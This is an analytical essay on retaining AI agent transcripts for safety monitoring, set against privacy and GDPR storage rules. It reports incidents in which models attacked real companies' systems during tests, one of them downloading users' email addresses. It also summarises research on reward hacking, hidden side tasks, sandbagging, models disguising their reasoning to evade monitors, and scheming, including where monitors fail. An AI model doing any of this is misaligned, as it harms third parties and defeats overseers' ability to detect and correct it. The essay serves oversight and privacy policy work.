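In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. The set included the fourth incident, which involved the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident dated from January, so its transcript was between 182 and 242 days old when Anthropic found it, and would already have been deleted under a 180-day retention limit.

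Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. It did this in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
2. Claude read those 9.2 million and flagged signs of misbehaviour.

The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic could search that many because a model did most of the reading. A longer retention period lets a provider store more text and have its software read more of it.

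Investigating an incident after it is discovered also takes time. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially allows eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could show whether similar behaviour occurred when nothing went wrong. A provider that finds an incident can save the relevant transcripts, but ordinary transcripts for comparison will keep expiring unless it saves some of those too. If an eight-week investigation started in September, a transcript from January would be at least nine months old by the end.

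### What the models' reasoning added

Tool calls and their results showed what the models had done, and the reasoning traces showed their differing explanations for it. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote at some point that the system it was attacking was real, but it continued the attack. In two of those runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it wasn't, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026. The internal research model eventually wrote that its target was real and stopped.

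A model that mistakes a real company for a simulated one might need clearer instructions about its environment, but one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway needs different training. Anthropic concluded in July, from what the models had written, that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended).

In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. Anthropic had meanwhile used the stored transcripts for experiments. Researchers cut a transcript off at an important moment, changed some of the evidence in it, and let the same model continue from there many times.

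One experiment added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model always abandoned its original route to publication only when a line in the transcript stated outright that a server was on the public internet. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less of its behaviour than the trace suggests.

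In another experiment, researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had decided to stop, a decision Anthropic had cited in July as a hopeful sign. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

In a third test, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each tool result from the run on its own, and concluded that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this for about 1% of its actions. Being in the middle of a task apparently made it much less likely to conclude from the same evidence that the systems were real.

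Researchers could not have done any of this with summaries or classifier scores. To restart a model from the middle of a task, they need the model itself and the exact text that was in its context, including the tool results. This is a good reason to keep raw transcripts of known incidents for a long time, but a weaker reason to keep other transcripts, which are needed only until someone has searched them. Traces also need careful handling as evidence, because Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors in a later test.

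Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and its "cognition", such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that to tell these apart, investigators need documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the agent's tools, as well as activity logs. They recommend that developers and deployers keep such information and give it to investigators on request. Public incident reports usually leave out the most useful parts, such as the chain of thought, because these can be sensitive.

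Anthropic's incidents had causes in all three groups. The open internet connection was part of the context. The transcripts alone could show that the connection existed, but not how the misunderstanding with Irregular arose. The models' biased reading of the evidence was a cognitive cause. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5's training had probably made matters worse, because it left out some exercises that teach a model to accept failure. Anthropic could not have checked this without records of how it trained the model.

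### Test transcripts and customer records

All these transcripts came from Anthropic's internal work, and the four incidents happened in hacking tests for which the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. Anthropic says those safeguards would have stopped the models. The review therefore doesn't show how many comparable incidents a search of three-month-old customer records would find, but it does show that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months in records that a company is free to read.

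Test transcripts also raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' records, because they normally describe fictional companies and people, and the tests ran on systems with no access to customer data. A company can therefore keep them for a year or more with little risk to anyone's privacy. Keeping customers' records that long would mean storing many real people's emails and medical questions.

The break-ins blurred this distinction. In the most aggressive of its four runs, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the users of a real company's application, 433 people by its count, and retrieved some of their chat histories. The transcript that proved the harm to these people probably also contained their data. Deleting it early would have protected them from a further leak but destroyed the evidence that anyone had taken their data.

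### A simple model of detection delay

Simple arithmetic shows how the retention period, detection speed and amount of stored data depend on one another. The delays here are invented for illustration.

The *detection delay* is the time between an event and the moment someone looks for it in the records. If a provider deletes records after R days, evidence survives only for events with a detection delay of R days or less. This share of events is F(R). If traffic is steady, the amount of personal data held grows in proportion to R. The provider in the earlier example would hold 90 million sessions if it kept records for 90 days, compared with 30 million at 30 days.

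Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution, so an event that nobody has noticed yet is as likely to come to light tomorrow as it was on the first day. If the average delay is m days, then F(R) = 1 − e^(−R/m). The results for two average delays follow.

| Retention period | Evidence preserved, 30-day average delay | Evidence preserved, 90-day average delay | Stock of data (30 days = 1) |
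|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 28% | 1 |
| 60 days | 86% | 49% | 2 |
| 90 days | 95% | 63% | 3 |
| 180 days | Over 99% | 86% | 6 |
| 365 days | Nearly 100% | 98% | About 12 |

Each additional month of storage adds the same amount of data but saves less evidence than the month before. With an average detection delay of 30 days, the first month preserves the evidence for 63% of events, the second adds 23 percentage points and the third only 9, because most events have already been detected. With a 90-day average, the gains shrink more slowly, from 28 points to 20 and then 15, so a provider that detects events slowly has more to gain from longer storage.

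A provider could also try to detect events faster. With a 90-day average detection delay and a 30-day retention period, it still has the evidence for 28% of events when it detects them. It could raise this to 63% by tripling the retention period, or by cutting the average delay to 30 days without extra storage. Faster detection would also limit the harm from these events.

Patterns that are spread over time need longer retention. If the first and last requests are S days apart, the whole pattern survives only if S plus the delay after the last request is no more than R. The share preserved is F(R − S). For a three-week campaign like the one run on a stolen key, with an average delay of 30 days, a 30-day retention period leaves only 9 days after the last request, so the complete record survives in 26% of cases. A 90-day period leaves 69 days, and the share rises to 90%. Part of the record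 may still be enough to recognise the campaign, so the chance of detecting it is higher than these figures.

The returns from longer retention decline smoothly only if monitoring is continuous. If a provider searches all its records once a year, detection delays are spread evenly between 0 and 365 days. Each extra day of retention saves as much evidence as the last until the period reaches a year, after which more storage adds nothing. The returns change even more abruptly when an outside event prompts the search. For the April incidents, extending a 30-day period to 80 days would have made no difference, but extending it to 113 days would have saved the evidence of every incident.

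The model also measures only whether evidence still exists, and someone still has to find it. Anthropic missed the January transcript in its first search in July, although the transcript was still available.

### What computer intrusions suggest about real delays

Computer security teams measure a similar delay, called *dwell time*, between an intruder's first entry and the discovery of the intrusion. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median dwell time for intrusions it investigated fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. The 2024 median was 26 days when an outside party told the victim about the intrusion.

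Dwell time starts with the first entry, so it includes the length of the attack and can be compared directly with a retention period. If dwell times were exponentially distributed with a median of 11 days, 30 days of records would reach back to the start of 85% of intrusions. With a median of 26 days, 30 days of records would do so for 55% and 90 days for 91%. Real dwell times probably have a longer tail, because spies try to stay hidden for months while extortionists announce themselves, so the true shares for long retention periods are likely to be lower.

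Detection times for the few known AI incidents vary just as widely. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible roughly a week after the models escaped, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Anthropic took about three months to detect its April incidents and at least six to detect the one from January, with no victim having raised the alarm. Misuse by customers may come to light faster, since victims of fraud or extortion have a reason to complain.

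Dwell times describe only the intrusions that someone eventually discovered, and this problem is worse in a provider's own figures. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, it can't find older events in its records, so every incident it knows about will have been detected within 30 days, however many older ones it has missed. To find out whether 30 days is enough, it would have to keep at least a sample of records for much longer and search them again later.

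## What a monitor loses when records are cut

A provider can also reduce the personal data it holds by storing less of each record. It could delete the agent's reasoning, the tool results or the early part of a long session, or keep only a summary or the classifier scores. Each cut makes different kinds of harm harder to detect.

Most of the evidence is about reasoning traces. Several experiments have compared monitors that could read the reasoning with monitors that couldn't, and a few have tested summaries. No published experiment seems to measure how much a monitor misses when tool results or early turns are deleted from agent transcripts, so the case for keeping those records is based on inference.

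### Deleting the reasoning

Monitoring models' reasoning became a prominent idea in 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, also showed that it can fail. When they made a monitor's verdict part of a model's training reward, the model learned to disguise its reasoning (recounted in Shiromani and Richter, *A False Average*, 2026). Later in 2025, the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described understanding of the subject as "still in its infancy" and raised the question of how to measure it.

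OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour from what the agent writes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the tests. OpenAI now reports results in its system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, and compares monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or everything.

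Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a cut record in *Terminal Wrench*. They told three models to look for ways to pass automated tests without doing the intended work (*reward hacking*), which produced 3,632 successful cheats on 331 command-line tasks. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, then gave a suspicion score to each of these transcripts and to 2,352 honest runs. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs, it caught 82% of the cheats with the whole transcript, but only 44% with just the tool calls and their results.

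That 38-point difference is probably too large. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that the reasoning in the full transcripts still refers to the instruction to cheat, which no real transcript would contain. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, the monitor caught 62%. That result may understate the loss, because an agent that cheats on its own initiative sometimes admits it too. The loss from deleting the reasoning in these transcripts is therefore likely between 18 and 38 points.

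METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested whether monitors could catch agents doing hidden side tasks. An agent might have to look up how many people voted in an Austrian election while secretly installing a software package with a known security flaw. The monitor was given only the main task. At a 5% false-positive rate, access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the average catch rate across all monitors from 52% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the smaller gain, but monitors without access to reasoning also caught Claude more often than GPT-5. The test used just six main tasks and nine side tasks. The runs with visible reasoning used fewer main tasks, because METR could not get visible reasoning under zero data retention and had to leave out any task that wasn't already public.

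Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring for misuse in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave nine models 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and used four of the same models as monitors. On average, the monitors detected 77% of the tasks when they could read the models' reasoning and about 65% when they couldn't. This comparison is looser than the others because the monitors that read the reasoning also saw the user's instruction, and Tian and colleagues don't report how often the monitors flagged harmless tasks.

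| Experiment | Agent | Behaviour to catch | Caught with reasoning | Caught without | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Cheating on coding tasks | 82% (62% with admissions edited out) | 44% | 5% |
| METR | GPT-5 | Hidden side task | 80% | 52% | 5% |
| METR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hidden side task | 78% (summarised reasoning) | 72% | 5% |
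| Tian and colleagues | Nine models | Malicious computer tasks | 77% | About 65% | Not reported |

The reasoning matters most when the actions have an innocent explanation. Shiromani and Richter sorted 1,095 of the *Terminal Wrench* cheats by whether a monitor needed the reasoning to catch them. It did for about 34% of the cheats that involved hollow or partial work, compared with 9% of those that involved tampering. When an agent replaces a system program to fool a test, the command itself is evidence of cheating. But a program that passes the tests and does nothing useful could just be bad work, and only the reasoning is likely to show that the agent knew it was useless.

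The same applies to misuse. In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, the user wanted to copy image files covertly so that someone could steal them later. The commands were the same as for an ordinary backup, and the monitor that saw only the commands classified them as harmless. Some misbehaviour barely shows in the actions. METR's GPT-5 monitor tended to fail when the agent could solve the side task in its reasoning and only had to slip a short answer into a notes file.

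### What the rates mean for a million transcripts

Suppose a provider checks 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates that Bercovich and colleagues measured, the monitor would miss 18 of the 100 with the full reasoning and 56 without it, a difference of 38. Deleting the reasoning would lead to 18 more misses than keeping the edited version. At METR's rates, deleting the reasoning would lead to 28 more misses for GPT-5 and 6 more for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

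In each case the monitor would also flag 49,995 innocent transcripts, because the researchers fixed the false-positive rate at 5%. With the full reasoning, that is about 610 innocent transcripts for every harmful one it finds. Without the reasoning it is about 1,140. A stricter cutoff shrinks the pile:

| False-positive rate | Innocent transcripts flagged per million |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 |
| 1% | 9,999 |
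| 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 |

A company that wants people to read what its monitor flags will need a false-positive rate much closer to 0.1% than to 5%. The monitor will catch fewer harmful transcripts at that rate, but none of these experiments measured how many fewer. METR chose 5% partly because a lower rate would have required many more innocent runs. Even at 5%, with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine the cutoff. Testing a 0.1% rate properly would require thousands of innocent transcripts, which providers have but most outside researchers don't.

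Deleting the reasoning could lead reviewers to read more people's records. Without it, the monitor would need a looser cutoff to catch 82% of the cheats again. If suspicion scores follow bell curves, the results in *Terminal Wrench* imply a false-positive rate of roughly 14%, so the monitor would flag about 140,000 innocent transcripts instead of 50,000. These figures are rough, but a looser cutoff would flag more innocent transcripts even if the scores don't follow bell curves. In the inbox example, deleting the agent's reasoning would remove its mention of the colleague's chemotherapy, but a reviewer would be more likely to open the transcript, where the tool results still contain her whole message.

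### Deleting tool results or early turns

Tool results are the obvious records to delete for privacy because they contain the emails, files and web pages the agent read, but they also contain the causes of much of what the agent did. Suppose a phishing email in a manager's inbox included a hidden instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and the manager's agent obeyed. Without the tool results, the log would show that the agent forwarded the messages but not why. A monitor couldn't tell whether the manager had been attacked, the manager was leaking company mail, or the agent had misread its task.

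Reasoning is least reliable as a record of what influenced a model when the influence came from a tool result. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received a hint about the user's views, either in the user's message or in an email chain, Slack messages or browsing history returned by a tool. When a model tailored its answer to the hint, its reasoning mentioned doing so less often if the hint came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the 15 models. A provider that kept the reasoning but deleted the tool results could therefore have no record of what influenced the answer.

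Tool results also show whether an action worked and what it accessed or changed. A command to download a customer database is much less serious if the server refused it. Even complete transcripts give little detail about these effects. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that when an agent runs a script, the transcript records one command but not the files the script reads or changes, the servers it contacts or the other programs it starts. The tool's output is often the only trace of these in the record, so deleting it leaves only the command.

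The 44% catch rate in *Terminal Wrench* came from a monitor that still had the tool results. Deleting these results along with the reasoning would presumably lower the rate further, though perhaps not by much for cheats that are obvious from the command alone.

Dropping the early turns of a long session mainly hides plans and permissions. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish its malicious package more than a thousand actions before it succeeded. A user's harmful instructions can also come early, and the later steps that carry them out can look harmless. This cut can cause false alarms too. If a user asks an agent to wipe a test database and the agent does so 200 steps later, a monitor without the request sees an agent destroying data for no apparent reason.

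The importance of early turns depends on the agent's task. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two sets of test transcripts. In the set with more open-ended tasks, the misbehaviour was more often spread over several steps. These transcripts had slightly fewer turns but more than twice as many tool calls per message. Keeping only the last few turns would probably harm the monitoring of agents doing open-ended tasks more than the monitoring of agents that follow a fixed procedure.

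A monitor also can't make up for a missing fact by reading more of what remains. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) constructed agent sessions in which the transcript alone could not distinguish the two cases the monitor had to tell apart. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, the same as guessing, whether the session had 2 turns or 64. Real cuts usually leave some clue elsewhere in the record. But if a privacy rule removes the only detail that distinguishes an attack from routine work, keeping the rest for longer won't help the monitor tell them apart.

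### Keeping only a summary or a score

Summaries lose less than one might expect, and for some purposes they work better than the raw text. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described in 2025 how Anthropic monitors models that operate a computer:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
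2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It cites the interactions that support its conclusions.
3. If the report looks worrying, a person reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

A request to click a button on a website could be ordinary software testing or part of a click farm, which uses fake clicks to cheat advertisers. One request isn't enough to tell which, but comparing hundreds of summaries makes it fairly clear. The monitoring system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

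Anthropic's staff compared the summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether harm had occurred. These are good results, but if the accuracy rate held across a million interactions, about 40,000 summaries could mislead whoever relied on them. In the third step, a person catches such errors by going back to the original text, which is impossible after the provider has deleted it.

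Tian and colleagues tried the same two-stage method in their misuse experiment. It improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the stronger of the two monitors. The model that wrote the summaries could read the records first, so this is evidence for summarising as a way to read transcripts. It does not establish whether a different monitor, looking for a different harm a year later, could do as well from the summaries alone.

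Cutting records would probably deprive a later monitor of fine detail. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a provider's summary of a reasoning trace may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If an agent wrote "this might be a real company" and then rejected the idea, a summary could report only that it believed it was in a simulation. The paper leaves the effect of such summaries to future work. METR's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain of only 6 points from summarised reasoning, is consistent with this concern but doesn't confirm it.

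Partial records, such as fragments of the reasoning, can also mislead a monitor. *Strained Coherence* (2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of conflict in a coding agent's reasoning to predict failure. It worked for runs with a moderate or large amount of reasoning text. In the third of runs with the least text (843 characters or fewer), the signal reversed, probably because the detector was reacting to words without their context.

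Summaries alone don't solve the privacy problem, because a good summary can still include private details, as in "User asked the agent to reschedule a meeting because a colleague is in chemotherapy." Anthropic applies the same access controls to summaries as to the original conversations, which seems right.

Classifier scores hold far less personal data than the full text, but they cover only what someone chose to measure while the text still existed. A reviewer can't use a fraud score to tell whether an agent broke out of its test environment. Sumers and colleagues point out that reducing each interaction to a number also makes patterns like the click farm hard to see, because every click gets the same innocuous score. Scores may still help to link a new case to an old account. But once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether a score was right, so a user wrongly flagged five years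 earlier would find it hard to clear their name.

### When more of the record helps less

A monitor can detect much misbehaviour without reading any reasoning. Shiromani and Richter found that actions alone revealed about 77% of the cheats. The other 23% required the reasoning, but this share ranged from 10% to 44% when they changed the monitor that read the actions and its false-positive rate. Bercovich and colleagues' action-only monitor caught only 44% of a larger set from the same collection. A provider that deletes reasoning might therefore recover part of the loss by using a better monitor, which would cost money but would not reduce privacy.

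Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Tian and colleagues' agents was assigned to overheat a computer's processor and force a shutdown. The monitor that saw only the commands correctly classified this as harmful, while the one that also saw the agent's reasoning classified it as a legitimate stress test. For the agent Mistral Large 2, all four monitors did slightly or clearly better without the reasoning. Shiromani and Richter cite work by Arike and colleagues in which withholding the reasoning sometimes made a monitor more accurate.

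A more serious objection is that the trace may leave out what drove the action. Gema and colleagues found such omissions when hints arrived through tools, and training can make the problem worse. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models that had learned to exploit flawed rewards. The models cheated at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on the others, but a monitor reading their reasoning mostly missed it, scoring at best 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one helped only a little, because the evidence often wasn't in the text.

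Guan and colleagues argue that a trace can be useful without recording every step. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor can still follow the calculation if it can fill in that step. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for hard problems, rather than a report on its thinking. On this view, traces should be most informative about plans too complicated for the model to carry out without notes, and much less informative about biases or simple shortcuts, which don't need notes.

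Long transcripts also cause problems for monitors. In METR's tests, 23% of the transcripts, mostly ones that included reasoning, were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to process, and METR counted each of these as "not suspicious". Newer monitors rarely hit the limit but can still lose track of what an agent is doing. GPT-4o, for example, overlooked an agent that stopped halfway through a machine-learning task to solve an unrelated puzzle. In *The Oversight Gap*, two of seven monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results didn't predict the drop.

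These are poor reasons to delete text, because a provider can change how its monitor reads instead. METR's planned remedy is to split long transcripts into pieces, and Anthropic's is to summarise them first. Both need the full record at the start. A provider should also test its monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it stores, since results from short ones may not apply to long ones.

### How far current models' reasoning can be trusted

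The value of a stored trace also depends on which model produced it. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. The disclosures mostly pointed to declining monitorability. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models.

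According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which the models were told to try. In OpenAI's overall alignment tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The reasoning of a model that isn't trying to hide anything may therefore still be quite useful to a monitor, although this is harder to count on than a year earlier.

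The trend is also hard to measure. Guan and colleagues found that an apparent fall in one of OpenAI's results was a statistical artefact. The test was for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Late in training the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the test was scoring the monitor on ordinary mistakes. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so Davies and Bearman caution against comparing their figures directly.

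A move to *looped* models could matter more than any of these results. These models pass their internal calculations through the same layers several times, so they can do more thinking before they write anything down. Press reports say that Astra is one, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small looped models and found that monitors with access to the reasoning still did much better than those without it. In several examples, adding loops made the final answer shorter, and the answer no longer explained what had influenced it, although the reasoning still did. If larger models behave the same way, a monitor would lose more when their reasoning is deleted than the general decline in monitorability suggests. However, results from a model with 1.4 billion parameters are weak evidence about Astra.

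In its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer that mainly makes misbehaviour visible. A lasting decline in how much reasoning traces reveal would weaken the reason to store them and make monitors depend more on tool calls and tool results, which contain most of the data about third parties.

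### Scheming

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the agent to cheat, hide a task or do something malicious, or trained it with a reward it could exploit. The experiments show fairly well what a monitor needs to catch ordinary misbehaviour and misuse. Scheming is different because the model has a reason to hide its goal from whoever reads the record.

It isn't obvious which layer would then matter most. A scheming model would choose actions that look normal, so its goal might show only in its reasoning, but it would also have a motive to hide the goal there. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can't easily do this when the task is so hard that it has to write out its thinking. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI reports Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks with no written reasoning.

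*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* gives its monitor only the user's requests, the tool calls and the tool outputs. It leaves out reasoning traces because they may be illegible or inaccurate, and because future models may not produce them. A provider that accepts this argument could delete reasoning traces with little loss to monitoring, but it would have to keep the tool outputs, and probably whole sessions, because the signs of scheming may be spread across many steps.

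There is little evidence from real use. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of agents it uses internally, and has said this monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. That is the company's own estimate about one incident, and it doesn't establish how well the monitor would detect a model that was hiding its purpose. Nobody can calculate the share of scheming cases that monitors catch in deployment, because nobody knows how many they have missed.

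## On what legal basis traces may be kept, and for how long

The GDPR allows a provider to keep agent transcripts for safety monitoring, but it doesn't set a fixed period. The provider needs a legal basis for holding the personal data, a further justification if any of it concerns someone's health, and a purpose that continues for as long as the data is stored. Under these rules, a provider can fairly easily justify keeping transcripts for 30 days, but would find it much harder to justify the 2 years that can follow a mistaken flag. The colleague's message about chemotherapy is a problem under either period, assuming that she and her manager work in Dublin, where the GDPR applies.

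### Who is responsible for the monitoring

While the agent reads the manager's mail and moves the meeting, the employer is the controller and the AI provider is its processor. The provider may therefore act only on the employer's instructions, and it relies on the employer's legal basis.

A provider that processes transcripts on a customer's behalf becomes a controller when it searches them for its own safety purposes. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing is a controller for that processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treats how long data is stored and who can access it as decisions for a controller. A provider makes both decisions when it keeps transcripts for 30 days whether or not the customer wants it to and lets its own staff read the flagged ones.

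A provider can argue that it monitors as a processor, because customers agree to the monitoring in their contracts and processors have to keep their systems secure anyway. That argument is reasonable for spotting a stolen API key, but weaker when the provider trains a classifier on a conversation or warns another company about an attack, because the customer asked for neither. Regulators look at who actually decides why and how the data is used, so a contract that calls the provider a processor isn't conclusive. The safest assumption is that the provider is a processor while the model does the customer's work and a controller while the provider checks the same text for misuse.

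A controller must have its own legal basis, inform the people concerned and answer their requests. OpenAI accepts this role for its consumer products in the EU, where OpenAI Ireland Limited is the controller. For business customers' content, it refers to its agreements with those customers. The colleague isn't a party to these agreements and has probably never seen one.

### Why consent and contract leave third parties out

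The GDPR lists six legal bases, and the two most familiar, consent and contract, don't cover the colleague. Consent has to come from the person whose data it is, so the manager can't give it for her. The contract basis requires her to be a party to the contract, but the contract for the AI service is between her employer and the provider. Her employment contract hardly helps, since employing her doesn't require an outside company to check her mail for cyberattacks.

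Providers don't rely on contract for monitoring, even where they could try to. OpenAI cites its contract with the user as the basis for answering prompts. To prevent fraud and misuse, it relies on a legal obligation where it has one, and otherwise on legitimate interests. For some steps to prevent harm, such as safety alerts about teenagers, it also cites *vital interests*, which is meant for protecting someone's life. That basis could justify acting on one alarming conversation, but not storing everyone's conversations in case one is alarming.

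### Legitimate interests in the inbox example

Legitimate interests is the usual legal basis for keeping monitoring records that mention third parties. The provider must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

A legitimate interest is easy to establish. The GDPR's preamble mentions preventing fraud and protecting networks, and an EDPB opinion of December 2024 on AI models gives detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection as examples. Other people's interests also count, including those of someone whose server an agent might break into. But the provider has to describe the interest narrowly, because "safety" could justify keeping anything for any length of time. A description such as "finding accounts that spread an attack over several sessions" gives some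 idea of which records the provider needs and for how many weeks.

Necessity depends on whether something less intrusive would work about as well. Catching a fraudster doesn't require knowing about the colleague's treatment. But on the day the agent clears the inbox, the provider can't tell which sessions will matter later, and a malicious instruction would be hidden in the same tool results that contain her message. A scanner that checks text live and stores nothing would intrude less but miss patterns that appear only across sessions. These reasons support storing the full text for a while. If summaries or redacted text would work equally well after the first week, the full text is no longer necessary from then on.

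In the balancing step, the controller considers what people can reasonably expect given their relationship with it. The colleague has no relationship with the AI provider. She told her manager about her illness and would not expect a reviewer at a software company to read about it. But the likely harm is small if software does nearly all the reading, few employees can open a record and the provider deletes the text within a month. A provider can't reuse one assessment for every retention period, because the period is one of the factors it has to weigh.

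Keeping an ordinary detail, such as a colleague being unable to come on Thursday, for 30 days under strict access controls would probably be lawful. A provider that kept the session for 2 years because of a mistaken flag would have to explain what it still hoped to find.

### When a law requires the record

If a law requires the provider to keep a record, legal obligation is the better basis. The provider then doesn't have to weigh its interests against the colleague's, and she has no right to object under the present rules. But the obligation must come from EU or member state law. An order from an American court doesn't qualify by itself, so a provider that wanted to comply with one would need another basis for the European data.

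Some laws set minimum periods for keeping AI logs, but such a duty justifies keeping only the records it covers. A duty to record when a system ran, for example, wouldn't justify keeping every email the system opened. When the required period ends, the provider has to delete the record or find another legal basis for keeping it.

### Health data and other special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other *special categories* unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions, so a provider could pass all three parts of the legitimate interests test and still have no right to store a diagnosis in a trace.

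Most of the exceptions clearly don't fit. The colleague hasn't given explicit consent or made her illness public. The exception for vital interests applies only to people incapable of consenting. The exception for substantial public interest requires a law that provides for the processing, and no EU-wide law clearly does this for general AI safety monitoring. The exception for legal claims could cover the transcript of an actual break-in, whose victims may sue, but not millions of uneventful transcripts.

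The provider's best argument is that it isn't looking for health data and can't know what is in a mailbox before the agent opens it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted a similar argument for search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019). A search engine doesn't have to check every page for sensitive data in advance, but it has to consider the prohibition on processing such data when someone asks it to remove a link.

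Other rulings are less favourable. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. An agent transcript is this kind of mixture. In *Russmedia* (2025), the court required an online marketplace to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them. That duty may not extend to monitoring, because publication does far more harm than storage in a restricted log, but the *Meta* ruling is harder to avoid.

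No exception clearly covers the colleague's diagnosis in a monitoring log. Regulators may tolerate brief, incidental storage, and they have more pressing targets. A provider that relies on this tolerance should still remove health data before storage where it can and keep the rest only briefly.

The flag may also be sensitive, because Article 10 restricts private companies' records of criminal offences. If a classifier scores the manager's session as attempted fraud and Anthropic keeps the score for 7 years, a court might treat the score as data about an offence, even without a conviction.

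### Storage limitation

Under the GDPR's *storage limitation* rule, a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purpose of the processing requires. The law sets no fixed period, so the controller has to choose one and be able to justify it.

The leading case is the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the data of around 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian regulator found that Digi had kept the copy for nearly 18 months for no purpose, and fined it 100 million forint (about €248,000).

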